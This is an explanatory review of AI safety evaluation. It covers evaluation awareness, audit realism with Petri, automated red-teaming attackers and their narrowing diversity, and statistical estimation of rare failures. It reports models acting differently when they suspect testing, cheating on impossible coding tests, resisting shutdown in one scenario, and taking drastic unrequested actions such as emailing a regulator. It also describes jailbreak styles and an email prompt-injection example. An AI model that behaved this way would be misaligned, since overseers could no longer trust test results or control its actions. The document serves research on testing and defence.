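A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Driving tests lack this source of error. A perception network may respond differently to simulated and real images, but only because the images differ, whereas a language model can reason about why it has received a request and what its answer will lead to.

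Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that evaluation awareness can cause both false confidence and false alarms. A model may behave well because it can tell it is being tested, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

One study measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model got up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

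The measured ability depends partly on which model wrote the real transcripts. Every model judged transcripts from one Claude model to be more like real use than those from other models. The difference between model families remained even when Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages of a conversation with new ones. A developer who replays old conversations with a new model may therefore leave traces of the old model in them.

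A model that recognises tests when asked may not think about them unprompted or act on what it recognises. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on benchmarks should specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They could make it behave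 in a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations.

Uncertainty about whether test results carry over to use can by itself make a test unusable. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a result only if it is more or less common in the test than in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam's outputs mention being tested in safety tests and in response to real prompts. The rates were about the same for most of the tests. The exception was jailbreak tests, where the outputs sometimes described the user as attempting a jailbreak. This may be useful, because Beam could respond the same way to a real attacker. Williams and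 colleagues also found that their replayed conversations prompted suspicion about as often as real traffic did, and far less often than ordinary tests.

### How to measure whether an audit looks real

Replayed conversations are less useful for rare situations, so developers also invent scenarios. Many use Petri, the auditing tool in which a language model, called the auditor, plays the user. The auditor also invents the system prompt and the tools' results, based on a short description of the scenario.

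Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of cue that can show a model it is being audited. Some belong to the task, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals, and removing them could defeat the purpose of the test. Others belong to the environment, such as tool results that contradict each other, and are usually avoidable. To reduce these, the update added a classifier that prompts the auditor to rewrite anything implausible, and the developers also revised the scenarios by hand. These changes together reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, as measured by what the models said.

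A count of such statements misses any suspicion that a model doesn't express. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore tested whether a judge model could tell audits from real use. The judge sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and picks which is the audit. The program repeats this with 25 or 30 different real transcripts. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real conversation, so a judge that can't tell them apart gives a rate of 50%. Asking the judge to rate one transcript at a time was less reliable, because the judge sometimes confidently labelled real work as a test.

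Fifty audits tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming tasks. Each task included a software test that was impossible to pass, and the auditor told the model not to change the tests. With Petri's usual invented materials, the realism win rate was 4.6%. When the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code, it rose to 32.8%. The rate at which the model cheated (the hack rate) did not change significantly.

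Realism could still matter despite this result. At 32.8%, the judge still identified the audit in two pairs out of three, so a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could have done so in both conditions. The experiment was also fairly small. With 50 audits per condition, it could easily have missed a change of less than 20 percentage points if the model cheated in about half of them.

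Even a win rate of 50% would not prove that the model behaves in simulation as it does in use. The judge reads finished transcripts, while the model under test acts partway through and may respond to a cue the judge overlooks. Kissane and colleagues add that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain about its situation.

A low win rate doesn't prove the behaviour is unrealistic. When the judge compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. Models also mentioned being tested in about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests. An audit about harm may therefore never reach a 50% win rate against ordinary coding sessions, however realistic it is.

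This may partly explain why real materials helped so little in a scenario where the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With real materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%.

Better-written user messages did not make whole audits more realistic, a mismatch between part and whole also seen with the small car's steering. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a language model that learned to imitate real users from examples in WildChat. In audits for flattery, this raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47%, almost as good as real messages, but the win rate of whole audits did not improve. The judge flagged unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but it still flagged the conversations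 for being about harm and for following too neat a story.

### When more realism changes the test

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses more computing power at each step of an audit. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. In each of two rounds, a copy of the target model criticises every draft and the auditor revises it. The copy then compares the revised drafts in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. The table shows the effect in 149 scenarios and the change in a judge's score for concerning behaviour.

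| Target model | Usual realism win rate | Win rate with revision | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The revisions also changed what the models were asked to do, so the last column does not necessarily show their true behaviour. The audits became longer, more gradual and less blatant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often went along with harm that was part of routine work, whereas it had refused in the usual audits, which announced the harm. Much of GPT-5.5's score in the usual audits came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator when it found evidence of wrongdoing and could reach no one in charge. The revised audits never put it in that position.

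Some audits drifted from their original purpose. GPT-5.5's criticism of the drafts mentioned the scenario's specific goal about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had a similar problem with Petri 2.0. Several models took fewer unrequested actions in the more realistic audits, probably because the opportunities came later, among mundane details, and the models missed them.

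The same researchers also put the target model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, which supplies the system prompt and tool definitions the model would have in use. In coding scenarios, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the win rates of the other four models tested stayed at 3% or less. Combining the real software with the revisions worked better than either method alone for every model.

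There is also a trade-off between realism and finding failures. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and explore several branches, which used about as much computing as revision. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the revised audits but looked much less realistic. They recommend extra turns for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, and revision for developers who worry that the model is behaving well only for the test.

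### Replaying failures in the deployed setting

To settle whether a failure found in simulation also happens in use, a developer would replay it in the finished product, with its own system prompt, tools and filters. The developer would draw separate random samples of the failures and passes from the search, then repeat each case several times in the simulation and in the product. The repetitions show how much of the disagreement between the two is chance, and the passes are needed to find cases that pass in simulation but fail in the product. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for driving benchmarks that report results this way, with counts for all four combinations of pass and fail. For language models there are some single examples, such as an attack that GPT-Red developed on a simulated vending machine and then used successfully on the real one.

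A replay leaves fewer signs of a test in the environment. The request itself may still contain some, but so would the same request from a real user.

Replays also take far less time for a chatbot than for a car. Fremont and colleagues would have needed about 230 track runs without a failure, which would take more than nine days at their pace, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.3% of simulated passes would fail on the track. A chatbot can answer 230 messages in minutes. Agents with live tools need more care because a successful replay can delete real files or send real money. Developers should test them with accounts and data created for the purpose.

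## Keeping the found failures different from one another

A search tends to return the same failure many times, so a developer who replays a hundred failures in the finished product may learn about only one problem. For example, the best attacker that Perez and colleagues trained came to rely on the word "invisible", and the search by Corso and colleagues kept returning pedestrians who walked up to a stopped car.

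### Why a search repeats itself

Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 60% of the time and another kind 50%. An attacker that always uses the first kind succeeds 60% of the time, and any mixture does worse. An attacker rewarded only for success therefore gains nothing by using the second kind, even though it works half the time. Adaptive stress testing has the same problem, because a less likely failure of a different kind always scores lower.

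Training adds to the effect because an attacker learns only from the attacks it tries. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) suggests that once reinforcement learning has found a few attacks that work, it makes the attacker more likely to repeat them, and the attacker soon tries little else.

### How attackers narrow as they learn

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) followed this process over 24 updates of a 14-billion-parameter attacker. Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A smaller model, the defender, answered them, and a classifier marked each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. Training then made successful attacks more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. After every second update, the defender learned to refuse some of the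 attacks that had worked.

Tava measured variety with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Over three runs, the average distance between attacks on the same request fell to between 60% and 64% of its starting value, while the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. Attacks that presented the request as hypothetical grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The attacks also became longer, which alone lowers the measured distance, but among attacks of similar length the distance still fell to about 70% of its starting value.

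Tava (2026) looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, by comparing the usual training with two variants, one in which the defender never changed and one in which the attacker learned at half the rate. In the table, a spread of 1 means as much variety as before training, and the last column gives the share of attacks that worked on the untrained defender.

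| Training | Spread after 12 updates | Spread after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender learns too | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Defender never changes | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Defender learns, attacker at half rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

An adapting defender seems to delay the narrowing but not prevent it. From the first update, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so rewarding only success favours a narrower set. By the end of the usual training, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely abandoned attacks that still worked about half the time.

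Tava ran each variant only once, and two runs with the same settings differed by 0.16 after just two updates, so the comparison at 12 updates is uncertain. The experiment also never changed the reward, which would test this explanation directly.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found a larger benefit from an adapting defender. An attacker trained alone used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Its variety was equivalent to using 1.9 tactics equally often, compared with 4.6 for an attacker trained together with its defender. Tava's results suggest that longer training could shrink such a gap.

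### How driving engineers spread a search

Corso and colleagues changed the reward for a failure from a fixed zero to a bonus equal to its average distance from the failures already found, multiplied by an adjustable weight. To compare two paths, they cut each into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of matching segments. A second failure in which a pedestrian walks up to the stopped car in the same way therefore gets almost no bonus.

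Another approach is to sample from the distribution of all failures instead of looking for the best one. In the system with five inputs, this would return C in 75% of draws, D in 22.5% and E in 2.5%. The search no longer returns only C, but it still seldom finds rare kinds of failure such as E.

Engineers can also track several requirements separately. Viswanadha and colleagues simulated a car at a junction with five other vehicles and required it to stay at least 5 metres from each. When they counted a run as a failure only if the car broke all five requirements, an older search method found no failures. Their bandit sampler recorded which requirements each run broke and which parameter ranges produced those violations, so it could learn from a run that broke only two. With five simulators running in parallel, it eventually found runs that broke all five. In other tests, it found slightly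 fewer failures than the older method, but they were more widely spread.

A search that maps the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions is less likely to settle on the worst failure. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) maps this boundary for a car's object detector. The program evolved two populations, one of driving scenarios and one of detector outputs, and tested them in pairs. A pair scored well if the estimated chance of a safe outcome near it was close to a chosen threshold. This method found more distinct stretches of the boundary than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm, and found them faster. Engineers can use such a map to build a monitor that switches to a fallback before the car reaches the unsafe side.

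### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues brought a similar idea to language models. They called it curiosity-driven because it borrows from methods that reward a learning program for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their attacker π maximises

E[ R(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ p_ref) + λ₀ H(π) + E[ λ₁ B₁(x) + λ₂ B₂(x) ]

R(y) is the harm score of the target's reply. The second term is the usual drift penalty, with an ordinary language model p_ref as the reference. H(π) is the entropy of the attacker's choices. The novelty bonuses are B₁, which falls as the test x shares more short word sequences with earlier tests, and B₂, which falls as the embedding of x becomes more similar to theirs. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

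A novelty bonus shrinks each time a test recurs, whereas entropy does not depend on past tests. An attacker that chooses at random among four old tests can therefore have fairly high entropy without ever finding a fifth. When Hong and colleagues used entropy alone, the tests did not become more varied in wording and became only slightly more varied in meaning. Making the attacker's sampling more random or keeping it closer to p_ref also increased variety, but neither matched the bonuses in both variety and success.

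The attacker trained with all the terms succeeded about as often as one trained only for harm when the task was to continue film reviews, and more often when the targets were instruction-following models. Better exploration can therefore raise the success rate when effective attacks are hard to find.

A search for varied failures can also turn up varied mistakes by the judge. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 with safety training, and print four of them in the main text. In one of the replies, the target tells the user that becoming a doctor is unrealistic because the user is a language model. In another, it denies that college football is a real activity. The classifier gave these replies toxicity scores of 94% and 51%, though they are strange and hardly toxic.

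Later results are mixed on whether encouraging variety makes attacks less successful. Padmakumar and colleagues found that a diversity term slightly lowered success on the kinds of goal used in training and raised it on other kinds. With a different target and judge, adding the term made training collapse, and the attacker almost never succeeded. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), making individual word choices more random did little to restore variety because the underlying strategy stayed the same.

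A bonus can also reward attacks that are new but useless. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) therefore gives it only to attacks that score above a set level of effectiveness. One part of the bonus rewards strategies that are rare among the attacker's other attempts at the same request, and another rewards new content. In a test with 30 requests, lowering the required level to zero raised the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut first-attempt success from 66.7% to 41.3%.

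### Named cells and several attackers

A novelty bonus rewards any difference, whether or not a tester cares about it. Quality-diversity methods instead start from a list of the differences that matter. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations, with 11 styles of attack, such as role play, to make an archive of 154 cells. Each cell keeps the attack with the highest harm score for that combination.

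During training, the program names a cell and asks the attacker for an attack that belongs there. The reward is the average over the target's replies of

P(category) × P(style) × harm

where the two probabilities come from judges that label the category and the style. An attack with a harm score of 0.9 that fits the category with probability 0.8 but the style with probability only 0.1 earns 0.072. Repeating a favourite trick therefore earns little when the program has asked for a different one. The program also stores past attacks by cell, so a strong attack can displace only weaker ones of the same kind.

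Wang and colleagues train four attackers at once and divide the styles among them. Every 400 steps, the program redistributes the styles. The attackers take turns, each receiving the remaining style it produces most often. The table compares this method with three others. The total score is the sum of the harm scores in the archive, so it can't exceed 154.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cells filled | Total score | Gemma 2 9B: cells filled | Total score |
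|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker without a diversity reward (REINFORCE) | 58% | 64.2 | 58% | 63.9 |
| Attacker that samples in proportion to reward (GFlowNets) | 74% | 80.2 | 75% | 77.0 |
| Evolving prompts without training an attacker (Ruby Teaming) | 58% | 45.5 | 82% | 74.8 |
| Quality-diversity with four attackers | 96% | 102.2 | 98% | 93.9 |

Dividing each total by the number of filled cells gives an average score of about 0.7 on Llama for all three methods that train attackers. On Gemma, the average was 0.72 without a diversity reward and 0.62 with quality-diversity. On a third target, Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.78 without the reward and 0.86 with quality-diversity. The total scores on Llama and Gemma therefore rose because more cells were filled, not because the attacks were stronger.

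A filled cell may also contain a failed attack, because any attack fills an empty cell whatever its score. The original prompts from public datasets filled 12% of Gemma's cells, with an average harm score of only about 0.12. Coverage of 98% therefore means the attackers produced almost every listed kind of attack, not that Gemma is vulnerable to almost all of them.

The number of attackers mattered less than the rest of the method. On Gemma, the total score was 91.3 with two attackers, 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight.

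### What counts as a different failure

Each of these methods has to measure difference, and the usual measures can be badly misleading. Song and colleagues compared the embeddings of prompts that shared a request, a strategy or both. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.65 for prompts with the same request but different strategies, and 0.35 for prompts with the same strategy but different requests. An attacker that uses one trick on a hundred topics therefore looks more varied than one that tries many tricks on a single topic. To correct for this, they remove the part of the embedding that identifies the request before measuring distances.

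Rewording also makes similar attacks look different. In Tava's follow-up, the overlap in three-word sequences between attacks on the same request hardly changed during training, even as most attacks came to share an opening. In the earlier experiment, only 13% to 21% of the final attacks counted as near-duplicates by embedding similarity. A tester who removed those would still have had many versions of the same template.

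Category labels avoid this problem but can make one weakness look like many. If role play gets around a model's safety training on any subject, that one weakness can fill all 14 role-play cells. Labels can also hide a weakness, because a cell that keeps only its best attack may discard another that works for a different reason.

Strategy labels come closer to what a developer needs. Song and colleagues counted how many strategies from an independent list of 397 appeared in equal numbers of successful attacks. Their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as an attacker trained only for success. The strategies that worked most often also differed between targets, so a search that relies on one strategy may make some models look safer than they are. But strategy labels describe what the attacker did, not the flaw in the model that a developer has to fix.

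### The repair test

The most useful thing to count is the underlying weakness, which driving engineers call a functional insufficiency. One way to do this is to repair one failure and see which others disappear, since failures that disappear together probably share a cause.

Suppose a search finds 100 prompts that make an email assistant send a confidential file to an outsider. The prompts concern payroll, contracts, medical records and six other subjects, and few share any wording, so they would score high on most diversity measures. The developer picks one prompt, finds out why it worked, repairs that weakness and runs all 100 again. She then undoes the repair and repeats the process with a prompt that still worked despite it.

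| Weakness | Repair | Failures removed by this repair alone | Failures left as repairs accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys instructions in quoted emails | Treat quoted text as information only | 70 | 30 |
| It checks a recipient's displayed name | Check the address instead | 26 | 8 |
| It loses track of the confidentiality rule in long conversations | Repeat the rule before every sending | 8 | 0 |

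Three causes account for all 100 prompts. The numbers in the third column add up to 104 because four prompts needed both of the first two weaknesses, so either repair stopped them. A prompt that can succeed through either of two weaknesses stops working only when both are repaired, so the developer should also test repairs in combination.

The test works only if the repair is neither too broad nor too narrow. An assistant that refuses to send any file would pass all 100 tests and seem to have had a single weakness, so the developer must check that ordinary tasks still work. A repair that is too narrow might block only one wording, which the developer can detect by rewording the prompt that caused the failure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenRT* that one attack method succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5% of the time and another 90.5%. They see such gaps as a sign that developers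 patch particular attacks, although the two methods may simply exploit different weaknesses.

A failure can also seem to disappear by chance, so the developer should rerun each prompt several times. If the repair involves retraining the model, the developer also needs a version retrained without the repair, since any retraining can change unrelated behaviour.

### Variety without frequencies

Developers need varied failures because a model trained on one kind of attack may learn to resist only that kind. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests this is one reason its defender, trained against a narrow attacker, struggled with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Developers also need variety to claim that they have tested a model broadly, because a hundred copies of one failure are evidence of only one weakness. Even a varied search supports that claim only for the kinds of attack it covers.

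None of this shows how often each weakness causes harm. In the email example, 70 of the 100 prompts exploited quoted emails because the search happened to produce many prompts of that kind. Only eight used long conversations, but if customers often have long conversations, that weakness could cause most of the leaks.

Methods that reward variety often discard any information the search had about how often each input occurs. An archive with one cell each for inputs C, D and E of the earlier system would hold one example of each, although C occurs thirty times as often as E.

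## Why search results are not risk estimates, and what can produce one

Red teams usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of goals, for which the judge records a failure. A search draws its tests from a proposal distribution, q(x), which the searcher adjusts until failures become common. The share of tests that fail is therefore the failure rate under q, not the probability that the model will fail in use. In the system with five inputs, a search that has learned to send only E gets a failure every time, although the failure rate in use is 4%. The share also changes during the search, because q changes as the search learns.

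Moss and colleagues use the share of failed tests to compare how well different methods find failures. They calculate the failure probability separately, using their model of how often each kind of landing approach occurs.

Risk also depends on severity, but an attack success rate (ASR) counts all failures equally. Suppose one assistant insults a user once in 10,000 conversations and another wipes a user's files once in a million. If losing the files is a thousand times as bad as being insulted, the second assistant poses ten times the risk of the first.

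### How the number of attempts changes the result

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. A red team can therefore report 1% or 63% for the same attack on the same model, depending on how many attempts it allows for each goal.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this distorted a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One attack added an optimised string of characters to each harmful request and succeeded 31% of the time. The other left the requests unchanged, varied the model's sampling settings, and succeeded 89% of the time. But the first attack got one reply per request, while the second got 392 and counted as a success if the highest-scoring reply was harmful. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, the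 chance of getting at least one harmful reply in 392 would be 98%. The paper likens the comparison to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

They then repeated the sampling experiment on two Llama 2 models. At most settings, a single reply was harmful about 20% of the time. But the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with temperature, the setting that makes sampling more random. This happened because raising the temperature spread the chance of a harmful reply over more requests. If one request in five always gets a harmful reply and the others never do, sampling 49 replies per request still produces one for only 20% of requests, whereas if every reply has a 20% chance of being harmful, it produces at least one for almost every request.

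Repeated sampling alone can rival sophisticated attacks. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests drew at least one reply that the judge counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% with about 50 attempts, although with a different judge. Anyone who presents a new attack that uses many attempts per goal should therefore show that it outperforms repeating the original request the same number of times.

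Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which rules out comparing success in one attempt with success in 392. Second, the requests and the judge must measure those quantities properly. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests failed this condition, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, only one asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Judge errors can also make equally vulnerable models look different, because the judge may make different kinds of mistakes on each model. If attacks on two models succeed half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, the measured rates can still be 60% and 46%.

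Even a well-measured attack success rate (ASR) is a probability only for attackers with the same goals, tools and number of attempts as the red team. To estimate risk, a developer still has to combine it with how often such attackers will try and how much harm each success would do. A red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible needs none of this, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism.

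### When a search finds nothing

A high success rate in a search doesn't mean that risk is high, but finding no failures might still suggest that it is low. Anthony Corso told Stanford HAI that confidence in the system grows the longer a search runs without finding a failure. Whether this is true depends on how the search chooses its tests.

Random draws from p let a tester make the claim precise. If n independent draws produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in use is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 draws. The calculation is the same as the one for 275 million miles without a fatal crash.

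The bound shrinks slowly compared with the number of messages people send to chatbots. A million randomly chosen messages without a failure would give a bound of three failures per million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, and at that volume the bound would still allow up to 7,500 failures a day.

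A search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because its tests aren't drawn from p. A thousand failed role-play attacks give no information about how often the model loses track of its instructions in a long document. At best, if the proposal distribution q stays fixed, the tests bound the failure rate under q. To get a bound for ordinary use, the tester must know that no input is more than M times as likely in use as in the search. The bound is then 3M/n. For most attackers M is enormous or infinite, because they would never write many of the messages that ordinary users send.

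One way to limit M is to draw each test from real use with probability one half and from the attacker otherwise. No input can then be more than twice as likely in use as in the tests, and 1,000 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate in use. Only half of the tests come from the attacker, but the developer can report the result as a failure rate.

Corso's claim still holds to some extent when a search is good at finding the kind of flaw in question. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If the search would find such a flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 9%. If it would find the flaw 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 44%. Engineers can estimate this detection rate by planting known flaws in copies of the system and counting how many the search finds, although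 planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

A longer search adds confidence only if it keeps trying new things. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that an optimiser can miss a failure because it searches the wrong attack surface or gets stuck before reaching the best solution. More time may help an optimiser that is stuck, but not one that is searching the wrong attack surface.

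### Weighting each failure by its frequency

Importance sampling makes up for the difference between q and p by weighting each failure among the n tests by how much more or less often it occurs in use:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed tests

Suppose a system fails in one region of its input space, and an input in use has a 0.00001 probability of falling there. The search sends 40% of its 1,000 tests to that region and finds 400 failures. If the ratio of probability in use to probability in the search is the same throughout the region, each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.4, or 0.000025. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 1,000 tests gives 0.00001, the correct failure rate. The raw rate of 40% is 40,000 times too high. Plain sampling would have needed 100,000 tests, on average, to produce one failure.

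Now suppose there is a second failure region, with a probability of 0.0001, that the search never samples. The true failure rate is 0.00011, but the estimate is still 0.00001, eleven times too low. The weights can't correct for failures the tester never sees. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can occur in use, but in practice that probability has to be large enough for some of the tests to sample it.

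The mistake may also be invisible in the data. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a system whose failures lie at both ends of a bell curve when the search covers only one end. Suppose a system fails when a sensor reading is at least four standard deviations too high or at least three too low. A tester who finds the first kind of failure and centres the tests on it will get an estimate of about 0.00003. The true rate is 0.00138, about 44 times higher, but each test has roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the other end. The usual measure of statistical error, calculated from the same tests, can still look reasonable.

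They instead estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a classifier to draw a deliberately oversized boundary around the failures, then estimate the probability of the whole region inside it. Under certain assumptions about the region's shape, the boundary contains every failure. The estimate may be much higher than the true rate, but it is less likely to falsely reassure the tester.

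In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) describe a simulation in which a proposal that missed some failures caused the same problem. They tested a controller that keeps a pendulum upright and can fail by letting it fall to the left or right. They also tested a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, where the search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's perception. The true failure rates were about 2 and 6 in 100,000. The table shows the results of ten trials, each with 50,000 simulations.

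| Method | Pendulum: average error | Pendulum: average size of error | Crossing: average error | Crossing: average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −39% | 81% | +15% | 28% |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% | 53% | −22% | 22% |
| Proposal that depends on the current state | −4% | 6% | −2% | 9% |

Plain sampling gave widely scattered estimates for the pendulum because the expected number of failures per trial was only about one. The cross-entropy method, a standard way of adapting q, gave consistent estimates that were about half the true value, because the adapted q pushed the pendulum in only one direction. An engineer who relied on agreement between repeated trials would therefore have trusted the wrong estimate.

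The third method chooses each disturbance according to the current state, so it can push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning. A run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 0.00003, so small differences between p and q can leave a few runs with nearly all the weight. Long conversations would cause the same problem.

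### Rare-event estimates in driving

Driving engineers have applied importance sampling to whole systems. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, estimated how often a simulated car, including its learned perception, would get into dangerous situations on a motorway. They trained models of human drivers on recorded US traffic to obtain p. They then ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous few per cent, moved q towards them and repeated this. The method produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling.

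Engineers can also use the weights to rank the dangerous situations by how likely they are in ordinary traffic, which helps them decide what to repair first. But O'Kelly and colleagues stress that the final probability is meaningful only if they can estimate how other drivers behave.

The savings can be larger for a single component. Plain sampling needs about 10 million tests to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) reached that precision with as few as one forty-third of the tests that plain sampling would need, in experiments that included a traffic-sign classifier. Its estimate was much less conservative than the earlier upper bound.

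Another method, called splitting, breaks a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose one run in ten brings a car within 10 metres of another vehicle, and one in ten of those brings it within 8 metres. If three more one-in-ten steps lead to a collision, its probability is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. At each step, the tester discards the safer runs and makes varied copies of the rest, so every step needs only a moderate number of simulations.

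*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses temporal-logic requirements to define these steps and treats random perception errors as the main source of uncertainty. Across several requirements, its method did better than plain sampling and two kinds of importance sampling. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses importance sampling and takes the probabilities for the weights from a statistical model of perception errors. Both methods can still miss a separate kind of failure. For example, splitting may discard every run heading towards that failure before the danger becomes visible.

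### Chance over prompts and chance over replies

A language model adds a second source of chance. If r(x) is the probability that a reply to prompt x is a failure, the overall failure rate is

P_fail = the sum of p(x) × r(x) over all prompts

Two chatbots can have the same failure rate, one in a million messages, but fail in different ways. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to any prompt. The second always gives a harmful reply to one kind of prompt, which makes up a millionth of its traffic, and never to any other. A tester can see the first chatbot fail by sampling enough replies to any single prompt, but has to find the rare kind of prompt to see the second fail.

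Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI did, accounts for both sources of chance, but only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. Methods for rarer failures usually account for one source at a time.

### Rare replies to a given prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Some of the increase may come from judge errors, which add up over so many replies.

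Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make the target less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample replies from this less safe version, the proposal q. If q is a thousand times as likely as the target to write a particular harmful reply, that reply gets a weight of 1/1,000. In one variant, q writes only the opening tokens and the target writes the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under the proposal and the target, so they don't affect the weight.

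The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the check covered only fairly common failures, because Angell and colleagues left out requests that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 replies. It can't confirm their much lower estimates, some below one in a million. The method also needs access to the model's internals. And if the less safe version fails in only one way, the estimate can miss other kinds of failure, as the pendulum estimate did.

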